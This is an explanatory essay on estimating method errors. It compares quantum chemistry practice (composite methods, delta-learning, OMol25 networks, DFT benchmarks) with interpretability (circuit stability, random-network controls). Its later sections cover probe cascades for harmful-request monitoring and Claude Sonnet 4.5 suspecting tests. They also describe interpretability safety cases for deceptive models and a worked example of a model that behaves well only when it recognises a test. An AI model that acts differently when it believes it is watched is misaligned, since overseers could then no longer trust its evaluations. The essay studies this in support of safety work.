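Such an entry would help explain the strange result for exact patching on Qwen-2.5, a distance of 0.49. A reader could use the number of prompts and the spread to see whether too few examples caused it. If the distance stayed high with more prompts, the check on groups of connections could show whether connections behave differently together than they do individually. The entry would also help someone choose between EAP and EAP-IG by listing how much computing each uses. On Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG uses five times as much computing as EAP and reduces the distance from 0.15 to 0.02, while on Llama-3.1 both methods score 0.01. A researcher working on Llama-3.1 would need to see the results for small circuits before deciding whether EAP-IG is worth the extra computing.

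## Using cheap and expensive methods together

A good benchmark helps a researcher choose between methods, but it is often better to use a fast method on everything and a slow one on a few cases to correct or check it. Chemists have worked this way since the late 1980s, and they now train neural networks on the results. Interpretability researchers can use the same arithmetic, which in one respect works better for them.

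### Borrowing the difference from a smaller calculation

Suppose a chemist wants a CCSD(T) energy in a large basis set. For a given molecule, the time for the slowest step grows as the fourth power of the number of basis functions, so going from 30 functions per carbon atom to 55 makes the calculation about 11 times longer. A composite method replaces it with three shorter calculations. The chemist runs CCSD(T) in a small basis set only, runs a faster method in both, and assumes that the two methods differ by the same amount in each:

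$$E_{\mathrm{CCSD(T)}}^{\mathrm{large}}\approx E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{large}}+\left(E_{\mathrm{CCSD(T)}}^{\mathrm{small}}-E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{small}}\right)$$

MP2 is second-order Møller–Plesset theory. *Can G4-like Composite Ab Initio Methods Accurately Predict Vibrational Harmonic Frequencies?* (2023) points out that the Hartree–Fock energies in the small basis set cancel, so that basis set contributes only the finer part of the correlation energy.

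For example, suppose MP2 gives an atomization energy of 195 kcal/mol in the small basis set and 210 in the large one, while CCSD(T) gives 190 in the small one. The estimate for CCSD(T) in the large basis set is $210+(190-195)=205$. The 5 kcal/mol difference between the methods doesn't make this estimate less accurate as long as it is the same in both basis sets, because the estimate uses MP2 only for the effect of enlarging the basis set.

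Chemists call this the additivity approximation. It assumes, as Martin explains in *Ab initio thermochemistry beyond chemical accuracy for first-and second-row compounds*, that improving the method and enlarging the basis set affect the energy almost independently. The error is the amount by which the two methods disagree about the larger basis set:

$$\left(E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{large}}-E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{small}}\right)-\left(E_{\mathrm{CCSD(T)}}^{\mathrm{large}}-E_{\mathrm{CCSD(T)}}^{\mathrm{small}}\right)$$

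A chemist can check the formula's error on smaller molecules, but finding it for the molecule of interest would require running the calculation that the formula avoids.

The best-known composite methods are the Gaussian-n series from Pople's group, which had collected the G1 molecules to test the first of them. *Many-Body Basis Set Amelioration Method for Incremental Full Configuration Interaction* (2024) describes their aim as reproducing a CCSD(T) result in a large basis set without running that calculation. Gaussian-2, or G2, applies the difference formula twice:

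$$E\approx E_{\mathrm{QCISD(T)}}^{\mathrm{small}}+\left(E_{\mathrm{MP4}}^{\mathrm{medium}}-E_{\mathrm{MP4}}^{\mathrm{small}}\right)+\left(E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{large}}-E_{\mathrm{MP2}}^{\mathrm{medium}}\right)$$

QCISD(T) is closely related to CCSD(T), and MP4 is fourth-order Møller–Plesset theory. Larger basis sets require faster methods.

LMU Munich's *G4(MP2) theory* gives average errors on 454 measured energies of 1.13 kcal/mol for G3, 0.83 for G4, and 1.04 for G4(MP2), a faster variant of G4 that uses lower-order perturbation theory. These figures make additivity look slightly better than it is, because the methods also include a "higher-level correction" with parameters fitted to measured energies. This correction offsets much of the average error that the other steps leave.

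*The QUEST Database of Highly-Accurate Excitation Energies* (2025) tests additivity more directly, on the energies needed to excite a molecule's electrons with light. For 503 excitations, it compares the additive estimate with a full CCSDT calculation in the larger basis set. CC3, a faster approximation to CCSDT, was off by 0.39 kcal/mol on average. Adding the difference between the two methods in a smaller basis set reduced this error to 0.12 kcal/mol. Across all the combinations of methods tested, the correction typically cut the error by a factor of four.

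The formula failed for excitations that move two electrons at once. For these, the CC3 and CCSDT energies barely change with the basis set, although more accurate methods show that the energy does change. The formula then adds almost no basis-set correction where one is needed. The QUEST team generally used more accurate methods for this step.

Molecules such as ozone, which can only be described well with several arrangements of electrons, cause similar trouble. According to Martin, MP2 is essentially unusable once the $\mathcal{T}_1$ diagnostic reaches 0.02, while CCSD(T) gives acceptable results up to about 0.055. Between those values, a composite method that uses both can fail because of MP2, the faster component, even though CCSD(T) still works.

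### Training a model to predict the difference

A composite method still needs an expensive calculation for every new molecule, if only in a small basis set. Δ-learning (delta-learning) avoids this. Chemists run a cheap and an expensive method on a sample of molecules and train a model $f$ to predict the difference from a molecule's structure. For a new molecule $x$, they run only the cheap method and add the prediction:

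$$E_{\mathrm{expensive}}(x)\approx E_{\mathrm{cheap}}(x)+f(x)$$

The faster method already accounts for most of the energy, so the correction $f$ usually needs less training data than a model that predicts the whole energy. When Raghunathan Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015, they trained models on 1% and 10% of a set of 134,000 organic molecules. For the remaining molecules, the models corrected the results of a very fast approximate method to about DFT accuracy.

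Δ-learning requires both the rough and the accurate calculation on the same molecules. *Towards self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials sciences* (Huang, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld, 2023) describes multi-level learning, which can combine a few accurate energies for small molecules with many rough ones for large molecules. A chemist might use a first-rung functional on every molecule, a double hybrid on fewer and coupled cluster on small fragments. Some versions assume that the methods form a strict hierarchy. This is a weakness because a higher-rung functional can be less accurate than a lower-rung one on a particular molecule.

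Huang and colleagues also warn that more training data is guaranteed to improve only the quantity the model learns to predict, and that other properties may or may not improve. They compare this to functionals whose energies improved while their densities got worse.

### Networks trained on 140 million DFT calculations

The networks in Meta's Open Molecules 2025 project (OMol25) predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms directly from the atoms' positions, without even the low-compute calculation. Chemists use coupled cluster to find out which functionals are accurate. Meta then used one of those functionals to calculate energies for millions of structures, and the networks learned from the results.

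*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 140 million calculations. They cover 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms, including pieces of proteins, battery electrolytes and metal complexes. The researchers chose the functional ωB97M-V because it is among the most accurate for a wide range of problems. Only double hybrids consistently do better, and they would have taken too much computing. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. Nearly all of them ran on Meta's servers when the machines would otherwise have been idle.

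*UMA* (2025) describes one family of these networks, whose developers began with the 75 million OMol25 calculations available at the time. The table gives Levine and colleagues' results for two later versions, as average differences from DFT in kcal/mol:

| Task | UMA-M-1.1 (medium) | UMA-S-1.2 (small, newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative energies of a molecule's shapes | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Adding or removing a proton | 0.55 | 0.53 |
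| Attraction between a drug-like molecule and a protein pocket | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.15 | 4.08 |
| Changing the total spin | 7.73 | 5.69 |
| Moving molecules more than about 6 ångströms apart | 3.18 | 0.74 |

The networks reproduce DFT very well when only a molecule's shape changes, but much less well when its charge or spin changes. Levine and colleagues found that larger networks reduced spin errors by only about a quarter, and concluded that size alone won't solve the problem. More data also has diminishing returns. When they trained one network on 35 times as many structures, its error on molecules with new chemical formulas fell from 2.05 to 1.35 kcal/mol.

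### How errors pass down the chain

All these errors are differences from ωB97M-V, so they leave out whatever ωB97M-V itself gets wrong. The total error has three parts:

$$E_{\mathrm{network}}-E_{\mathrm{exact}}=(E_{\mathrm{network}}-E_{\mathrm{DFT}})+(E_{\mathrm{DFT}}-E_{\mathrm{CC}})+(E_{\mathrm{CC}}-E_{\mathrm{exact}})$$

Suppose the network's error is typically 1 kcal/mol, the functional's is 3 and the third error is 0.5. If all three have the same sign, the total is 4.5 kcal/mol. If they are independent, the total is typically $\sqrt{1+9+0.25}=3.2$. In that case, halving the network's error would reduce the total only to 3.1, because most of the total comes from the functional.

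Because a network learns from many similar structures, it can average out some of the random numerical noise in its labels, but not the functional's consistent errors. A network that copied ωB97M-V perfectly would also copy its large error on the carbon cages, yet it would have zero error when tested against DFT.

The evidence for the functional's accuracy is also uneven. Metal complexes account for about a fifth of the atoms in OMol25, but chemists have fewer reliable reference values for transition metals than for organic molecules. Anyone who uses such a network on a new class of molecules should compare a few of its predictions with coupled cluster, or with a better method if several arrangements of electrons matter. Comparing them only with DFT would miss the largest part of the error.

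### Whether DFT is dead

In 2025 the theoretical chemist Markus Reiher told a conference that DFT was dead. According to Chemistry World's *Some researchers are declaring the death of DFT*, he was referring to Meta's work on OMol25. He and Raphael Husistein argued the point at greater length the next year in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*. They report that more than 90% of quantum-chemical calculations use DFT, and predict that within a decade chemists will stop using it as their main source of molecular energies.

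Husistein and Reiher's best argument is speed. They optimised the shape of naphthalene, a molecule of 18 atoms, from 101 starting structures. On a desktop processor, each step took 29.3 seconds with the hybrid functional PBE0 and between 0.03 and 0.47 seconds with nine networks, which were roughly 60 to 1,000 times faster. They offer these timings only as a rough guide, because the results depend on the hardware and the size of the molecule. They also expect coupled-cluster energies to replace DFT labels in the training data, which would remove the error introduced by the functional.

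CCSD(T) is far too slow to calculate energies for 140 million structures with up to 350 atoms. Chemists are more likely to train a network on DFT energies and then correct it with a smaller number of coupled-cluster energies, so DFT would still supply most of the data. Huang and colleagues argue that chemists will always need DFT as a reference, because no training set can represent all of chemistry. One estimate puts the number of possible drug-like molecules alone at $10^{60}$.

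Karen Sargsyan and Chao-Ping Hsu argue in *Position* that machine learning should lead the development of new approximations, but that traditional methods remain valuable for everyday work and as a source of reference data. They also warn of silent failures, in which a network gives a wrong answer for an unfamiliar molecule without any sign that it is wrong.

Husistein and Reiher acknowledge that many networks ignore a molecule's total charge and spin, and that most have no built-in estimate of their own uncertainty. They also acknowledge that a network with small errors in its forces can still fail in simulations of moving atoms. But they point out that DFT has no reliable error bars either, and that chemists judge functionals partly by "gut feeling".

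Their forecast is plausible for routine calculations on ordinary organic molecules, where the best networks already agree closely with DFT. It is less convincing for metal complexes that change charge or spin. The forecast also concerns only the everyday use of DFT, and chemists could stop using DFT that way while still relying on it to produce training data.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

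The subtraction in a composite method also works in interpretability. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features and a researcher wants to know their average effect on some behaviour. A fast method scores every feature, and the average is 0.12. The researcher then measures 400 randomly chosen features exactly and finds that the exact scores are 0.03 lower than the fast ones on average. If $c_i$ is a fast score and $e_i$ an exact one, the corrected average is

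$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{100{,}000}\sum_{\mathrm{all}}c_i+\frac{1}{400}\sum_{\mathrm{sample}}(e_i-c_i)=0.12-0.03=0.09$$

The researcher has fast scores for every feature, so only the second term is uncertain. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{400}=0.005$, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.10. If the exact scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, using them alone would give a standard error of 0.015. The researcher would need 3,600 exact measurements, nine times as many, to reach 0.005 without the fast scores.

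Interpretability researchers have an advantage here over chemists, who have to assume that a difference found in a small basis set also holds in a large one. The researchers only have to choose the 400 features at random, so that they represent the rest. The fast method can then be wrong by any constant amount without affecting the result. If its errors vary a lot from feature to feature, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

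Statisticians call this a difference estimator. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which combines a few true labels with many machine-learned predictions to get confidence intervals for averages, medians and regression coefficients. Zhang, Zheng and Wang corrected attribution patching in a similar way.

The correction helps only if the fast and exact scores are closely related. If both have a standard deviation of 0.30 and their correlation is $\rho$, the differences have a standard deviation of $0.30\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. To get 0.10, the correlation has to be about 0.94. At 0.5 the fast scores add nothing, and below that they make the estimate worse. A later version of prediction-powered inference deals with this by giving the fast scores a weight $\lambda$:

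$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar e_{\mathrm{sample}}+\lambda\left(\bar c_{\mathrm{all}}-\bar c_{\mathrm{sample}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the estimate above, and $\lambda=0$ ignores the fast scores. Researchers can choose the value that gives the smallest standard error.

Rare, large failures are a greater danger. Suppose one feature in 1,000 has an effect of 10, but the fast method gives it a score of zero. These features raise the true average by 0.01, which is twice the standard error. But a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them, and the confidence interval would then be narrow and wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by sampling more heavily where the method often fails, such as attention heads with gradients close to zero, and giving those measurements less weight to compensate.

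The corrected average also has any errors that the exact method has. If two features can replace each other, exact patching may give both a score near zero, and the corrected average will then do the same. Similarly, the OMol25 networks reproduce the errors of ωB97M-V, the density functional used to calculate their training data.

### Checking what a screen discards

Researchers often want to find the few features that matter, not the average effect of them all. They usually make a shortlist with attribution patching and check it with exact patching. Suppose a researcher shortlists 1,000 of the 100,000 features and exact patching confirms 700. This removes 300 false positives, but the researcher still doesn't know whether attribution patching missed important features among the other 99,000. Chemists who screen molecules by computer have the same problem, because they test only the shortlisted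 molecules in the laboratory and don't find out which of the rejected ones would have worked.

The remedy is to test a random sample of the discarded features. Suppose the researcher tests 300 and none of them matters. If a fraction $p$ of the discarded features matter, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the discarded features matter. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

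One per cent of the 99,000 discarded features is 990, which is more than the 700 important features that the screen found, so the researcher still can't rule out that the shortlist missed over half of the important features. To show with the same confidence that it missed no more than 70, they would have to test about 4,200 discarded features and find none that matter. That is over four times as many exact measurements as the shortlist needed, so showing that a circuit or a list of features is complete takes far more work than showing that its members are real.

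### Probes that pass doubtful cases to a larger model

AI developers use a similar arrangement, a cascade, to detect harmful requests. A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it can check every request. Wiblin reports from his interview with Nanda that a language model monitor might cost 100 times as much. He also mentions probes that identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy.

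Even that may not be accurate enough for a probe working alone. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the probe wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. For every million requests, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. In a cascade, the developer sets the probe to flag more requests and uses a larger model to determine which of them to block. The table shows an invented example in which the probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The larger model blocks 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

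| Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 20,000 |
| Blocked by the larger model | about 86 | about 100 |

If the probe uses one unit of compute per request and the larger model uses 100, the cascade uses about three units per request on average, instead of 100 with the larger model alone. It also blocks only about 100 harmless requests in a million. But the 10 harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the larger model, so improving that model wouldn't catch them.

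Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate models to check what users asked and what Claude answered. This added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude and raised the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The successor system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with lightweight classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing. A version with probes needed one-fortieth of the computing of a large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

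In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind similarly found that pairing probes with a language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. These results helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. The paper also showed that a probe can do badly when real traffic differs from its training examples.

The refusal rate is an upper limit on false alarms, but it doesn't measure misses. Anthropic also had testers spend more than 1,700 hours attacking its system, which is useful evidence, but only about the kinds of attack they tried. A cascade also depends on the probe's score showing which cases are doubtful. Chemists face the same difficulty with networks that trigger a new reference calculation when their estimated uncertainty is high. Husistein and Reiher cite a study in which these uncertainty estimates were much too low.

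A developer can find the probe's confident mistakes only by sending the larger model a random sample of the requests that the probe let through. When harmful requests are rare, the sample has to be large. In the invented example, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about one of the 10 harmful requests that the probe missed. Checking a tenth of all traffic would raise the average cost from three units per request to about 13. A developer might do this only for a few days after each change to the model or the probe, when the probe's old error rates are least likely to hold.

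## Reporting uncertainty for a single claim

An error rate describes many cases, but people usually act on one result, such as the barrier of one reaction or the explanation of one behaviour. Chemists can use benchmark errors to estimate how likely a new calculation is to be wrong by more than a given amount, though few papers report this probability. Interpretability researchers have begun to measure how much their results change when they repeat an analysis, and the changes are often large.

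### From an average to the odds of a large error

A mean absolute error (MAE) of 3 kcal/mol does not mean that the next calculation will be off by about 3. If a method's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\approx0.80\,\sigma$$

and 95% of the errors are smaller than $1.96\,\sigma$, which is about 2.5 times the MAE. With an MAE of 3, about 42% of errors are larger than 3, one in 20 is larger than 7.4, and only 21% are within chemical accuracy. For a reaction barrier at room temperature, an error of 7.4 changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 260,000.

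Real errors are seldom normal. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, therefore recommend two numbers that don't assume any particular distribution. One is the share of benchmark errors no larger than a limit $\eta$ that the user chooses:

$$C(\eta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(|e_i|\le\eta\right)$$

where the bold 1 counts an error if it is within the limit. The other, $Q_{95}$, is the size that 95% of the errors stay below. Pernot and Savin calculated both for nine functionals on the atomization energies of 222 molecules, after dividing each error by the number of atoms in the molecule. Three of the functionals had nearly the same MAE (in kcal/mol per atom):

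| Functional | MAE | Median error | Within 1 | Within 2 | $Q_{95}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 75% | 92% | 2.5 |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90 | 0.30 | 76% | 86% | 3.9 |
| PBE0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 68% | 90% | 3.0 |

CAM-B3LYP is usually the most accurate of the three, but its worst errors are larger than the others'. Its $Q_{95}$ is more than four times its MAE, compared with 2.5 times for a normal distribution. In a sequel, Pernot and Savin (2020) compared the functionals molecule by molecule. Switching from B97-1 to CAM-B3LYP improved the result for 67% of the molecules, by 0.6 on average, and worsened it for the other 33%, by 1.3 on average. Although the MAE gives no reason to choose either functional over the other, a chemist who will calculate hundreds of energies and look at the overall pattern might prefer CAM-B3LYP, while one who can't tolerate a large error should prefer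 B97-1.

Machine-learned methods can have the same problem in a stronger form. Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, studied a model trained on the CCSD(T) energies of 1,000 small molecules. On 6,211 other molecules, its MAE was 1.26 kcal/mol, slightly lower than the 1.31 of MP2, a fast wavefunction method. Its error was within 1 kcal/mol for 65% of these molecules, compared with 46% for MP2. But its $Q_{95}$ was 4.7 kcal/mol, compared with 3.35 for MP2, and some of its largest errors were for molecules with several double bonds or rings.

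A mean absolute error (MAE) below 1 kcal/mol doesn't guarantee chemical accuracy. The composite method G4(MP2) had an MAE of 0.79 kcal/mol on 469 molecules, yet Pernot and Savin found that about 20% of its errors were larger than 1 kcal/mol and 5% were larger than 2.2 kcal/mol.

These statistics are themselves uncertain. Pernot and Savin advise against trusting a $Q_{95}$ from fewer than about 100 molecules. Even with 222 molecules, the 95% confidence interval for CAM-B3LYP's $Q_{95}$ ran from 3.4 to 4.9. The new molecule also has to resemble those in the benchmark. B3LYP's error in the total atomization energy grows with molecular size, so for an organic molecule of more than 40 atoms it will be larger than any error in this set. Pernot and Savin divided by the number of atoms for this reason.

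### Signed errors, second functionals and ensembles

Chemists often report the average signed error next to the MAE. On the total atomization energies of the same molecules, PBE had an MAE of 18.9 kcal/mol and an average signed error of 17.9, so nearly all its errors were in one direction. For PBE0 the figures were 5.5 and 1.0, so its errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled in the average. Subtracting the average signed error therefore removes some of PBE's error but little of PBE0's. Even for PBE, the errors that remain have a standard deviation of 15.5 kcal/mol.

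Many papers also report the largest error. CAM-B3LYP had the lowest MAE on these energies, 4.2, but was off by 32.7 for one molecule. The maximum is a useful warning, though it depends on a single case, whose reference value might be wrong. $Q_{95}$ is less sensitive to such cases.

None of these numbers depends on the molecule under study. To check the result for that molecule, chemists repeat the calculation with another functional. In *Best-Practice DFT Protocols for Basic Molecular Computational Chemistry*, Bursch, Mewes and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing a hybrid with a functional from a lower rung, and in critical cases trying hybrids with different amounts of exact exchange. For example, the third-rung functional r²SCAN overestimates the attraction between anthracene and a small positively charged ring because of leftover self-repulsion. A large difference between the results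 from r²SCAN and its hybrid version is a sign of this error.

Agreement between two functionals is weaker evidence, since they may share an error, such as a missing dispersion correction.

The functional mBEEF has an automatic version of this check. Its developers vary its parameters to produce a large ensemble of slightly different functionals, and use the spread of the ensemble's energies as an error bar. They set the range of the parameters so that the spread is about as large as mBEEF's known errors. According to Pernot and Savin, mBEEF and its relatives are the exception in offering any uncertainty for a new result. Later work has shown that this way of setting the range is biased. More basically, varying the parameters can't reveal an error in the form of the equation. If the equation contains no long-range attraction, neither does any member of the ensemble, and the members may all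 give nearly the same wrong answer.

Ensembles are more useful for comparing two results. Suppose the barrier of one reaction ranges from 15 to 21 kcal/mol across the ensemble and the barrier of another from 18 to 24. The ranges overlap, but if the second barrier is 3 kcal/mol higher in every member, the chemist has good reason to think that the first reaction is faster. Pernot and Savin cite several studies of catalysts that drew reliable conclusions from moderately accurate DFT by keeping track of such correlations.

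### Best-practice protocols and actual practice

Bursch and colleagues put the choice of functional late in their protocol. The chemist first checks whether a single arrangement of the electrons describes the molecule well enough for DFT. A gap of less than about 0.5 to 1 electronvolt between the highest occupied and lowest empty orbitals is an early warning that it may not. The chemist then includes the solvent and searches for the different shapes the molecule can take, because a measurement in solution averages over many of them. The chemist chooses a functional and basis set only after these steps, using a colour-coded table that lists the main error to expect from each combination.

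The protocol favours methods that seldom fail badly over those with the best average on GMTKN55, as ranking by $Q_{95}$ instead of the MAE would. Bursch and colleagues acknowledge that some of the advice comes from personal experience. They also recommend methods that their own group developed. A Loughborough University group has started using one of these, r²SCAN-3c, as its default for finding molecular structures. Its page, *Best-Practice DFT Protocols*, advises some caution about the recommendation because it comes from the method's developers, but calls the arguments sound. *General Recommendations*, in the manual for the widely used quantum chemistry program ORCA, also refers users to the protocol.

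There is much less evidence that chemists follow such advice. *A Trip to the Density Functional Theory Zoo* (Goerigk and Mehta, 2019) examined an annual online poll of favourite functionals from 2010 to 2017. PBE came first in five of the eight years and PBE0 in three, and B3LYP was always in the top group. On GMTKN55, PBE ranked 185th, PBE0 154th and B3LYP 197th out of 216. A third of the top group in the 2017 poll were among the 16 worst methods on GMTKN55. The poll results showed no shift towards better methods over the years.

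The poll probably makes practice look worse than it was. Nobody knows who voted, and chemists who chose "B3LYP" may have added a dispersion correction when they used it, which would have raised its rank from 197th to 72nd. PBE is also popular for solids, which GMTKN55 doesn't test. But Bursch and colleagues also complained in 2022 that some programs had outdated defaults and that chemists still frequently used B3LYP with a small basis set called 6-31G\*. This combination leaves out dispersion, which makes attractions too weak, while the small basis set makes them too strong. The errors partly cancel, so the results can look better than they should.

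Zois and Tzeli (2024), in *A Critical Look at Density Functional Theory in Chemistry*, criticise people who use DFT as a "black box" to add a few calculations to an experimental paper. They say that many look for a functional and basis set that match the experiment and then trust the same combination for other predictions. The paper doesn't count how many do this, but such a match can be luck. If a functional's errors have a standard deviation of 4 kcal/mol, it will come within 1 kcal/mol of a measurement about 20% of the time. Among ten functionals with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. Real functionals share many of their errors, which lowers this figure, but a match found by searching is still weak evidence that the combination will be accurate for the next molecule.

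### How much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search

Interpretability researchers usually publish one circuit without an error bar. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much circuits found by attribution patching and related methods vary across repeated searches. It covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

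Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on many individual prompts, and the standard deviation was often about half of the average effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts makes the uncertainty in the average ten times smaller than the variation between prompts. A connection with a large effect is then fairly sure to be included in the circuit, but many connections may lie close to the cut-off, and a small change in their scores can move them in or out.

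To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit with each set. They compared two circuits $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

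The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would have 72 in common. The average rose to 0.790 with newly generated prompts and to 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, although the last figure excludes the verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Fresh prompts may have given higher averages because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and so behaves like a smaller dataset. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is worrying if these methods are to be used on much larger models.

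Changing the settings had a larger effect. The table shows seven circuits for the year task in the chat version of Llama. The last column, calculated from the published Jaccard indices, gives the number of connections each circuit shares with the most typical of the seven, which has 28 connections. EAP-IG is the version of EAP that averages gradients between two prompts.

| Method and setting | Answers that differ from the model's | Connections | Shared |
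|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, replacement from the paired prompt | 20% | 16 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, average as replacement | 19% | 28 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, separate average for each position | 41% | 33 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, median score over prompts | 20% | 10 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 20% | 17 | 4 |
| EAP | 20% | 23 | 15 |
| Gradients at the two original prompts only | 20% | 16 | 13 |

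Some of these differences are harmless. All 16 connections in the first circuit are also in the second, so those two circuits differ only in size. But the circuit with 10 connections shares only three with the larger one, and it reproduces the model's answers about equally well.

The results for indirect object identification look even less stable, with two circuits that share only one connection. They are weaker evidence, however, because there is little reason to expect two poor explanations to match. The circuits for this task had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model at least 69% of the time.

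Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 connections each reach 0.8 when they share about 89. The authors describe this threshold as tentative. The index also counts every connection equally, so it could be low even when the important connections are stable and only the less important ones change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found such a stable core on its copying task.

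### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A stable result can still be wrong. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent activity in its brain. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% significance test, as about one in 20 meaningless patterns will by chance. The standard correction for multiple tests removes these false positives.

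A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can probably learn that the activations for "awful" go with bad reviews. Its accuracy would then come from information in the text, not from anything the network has learned. Researchers can detect this by comparing a probe with the same probe trained on a random network, but not by comparing it with random guessing.

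The comparison can be a formal test. A researcher applies the same analysis to $B$ randomised networks and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real one. The probability of such a result, if training made no difference, is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%. The test doesn't require retraining the language model. Other controls take even less computing, such as randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations in a random direction or shuffling the labels. Each control tests something different, so the researcher has to choose one that fits the claim. Shuffling the labels, for instance, tests whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything.

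More sophisticated methods need such controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Denis Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm, can also produce explanations for random networks. The risk is greatest when the researcher allows a very flexible match.

The circuits for the year task should also have a control. Six of the seven disagree with the model on 19 or 20% of prompts, although some share very few connections. Perhaps the model has several ways of doing the task, or perhaps almost any small circuit would disagree with it on 20% of prompts, for example because the model often gives the same few answers. Running random circuits of the same size would show which explanation is right.

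### Interpretability evidence in safety documents

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a system card that describes its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests, but it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. For the model's 2025 system card, Anthropic used interpretability to investigate whether this suspicion explained the good behaviour.

The researchers compared SAE features at different stages of training and found that features for fake or suspicious situations had become more active on test prompts. When they suppressed the model's representations of being in a test and ran the tests again, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. They also suppressed random features as a control, because disturbing a model's activations in any direction can change its behaviour.

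This is better evidence than a feature's label alone, because the researchers changed the representation and saw the behaviour change. It supports the claim that recognising tests made the results look better, but shows only roughly by how much. Suppression may leave some of the recognition in place, which would make the model look too good, or it may damage the model in other ways, which would make it look too bad. The rate of bad behaviour after suppression could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

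A safety case makes the larger claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, outlines what a safety case might contain for models more dangerous than those of the time. In the sketch based on interpretability, the developer looks for features linked to deceptive reasoning and checks that they stay inactive while the model does a sample of its normal work. The developer also tests the method on models it has trained to deceive.

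The weak point of such a case is the miss rate. If the method caught all 30 deceptive models in a test, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 10% of models like those. A model that became deceptive by accident might not be like them. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini support a much narrower claim, that a request is probably harmful. Researchers can measure error rates for that claim directly because they can label the requests.

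### New models and models that suspect a test

Error rates from a benchmark apply to a new case only if it resembles the cases in the benchmark. Chemists can often judge this from the elements in a molecule, its size and charge, and whether one arrangement of its electrons is enough to describe it. Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of properties to check for models. A new model may differ from the last in size, training data and the way it reasons, and nobody knows which of these differences matter for a given method. The drop in stability from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.2-1B suggests that size might matter, but three models, two of them closely related, can't establish a trend.

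Each new model therefore needs its own measurements. A developer can at least repeat the old tests on it and report whether the error distribution has changed. Similarly, a chemist might recalculate a few reference molecules before using a functional on a new class of compounds.

A second difficulty has no counterpart in chemistry. A molecule has the same energy whether or not someone is testing a functional on it, but a language model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those, and misbehaves on 5% of the prompts it takes to be real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

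$$0.8\times0+0.2\times5\%=1\%$$

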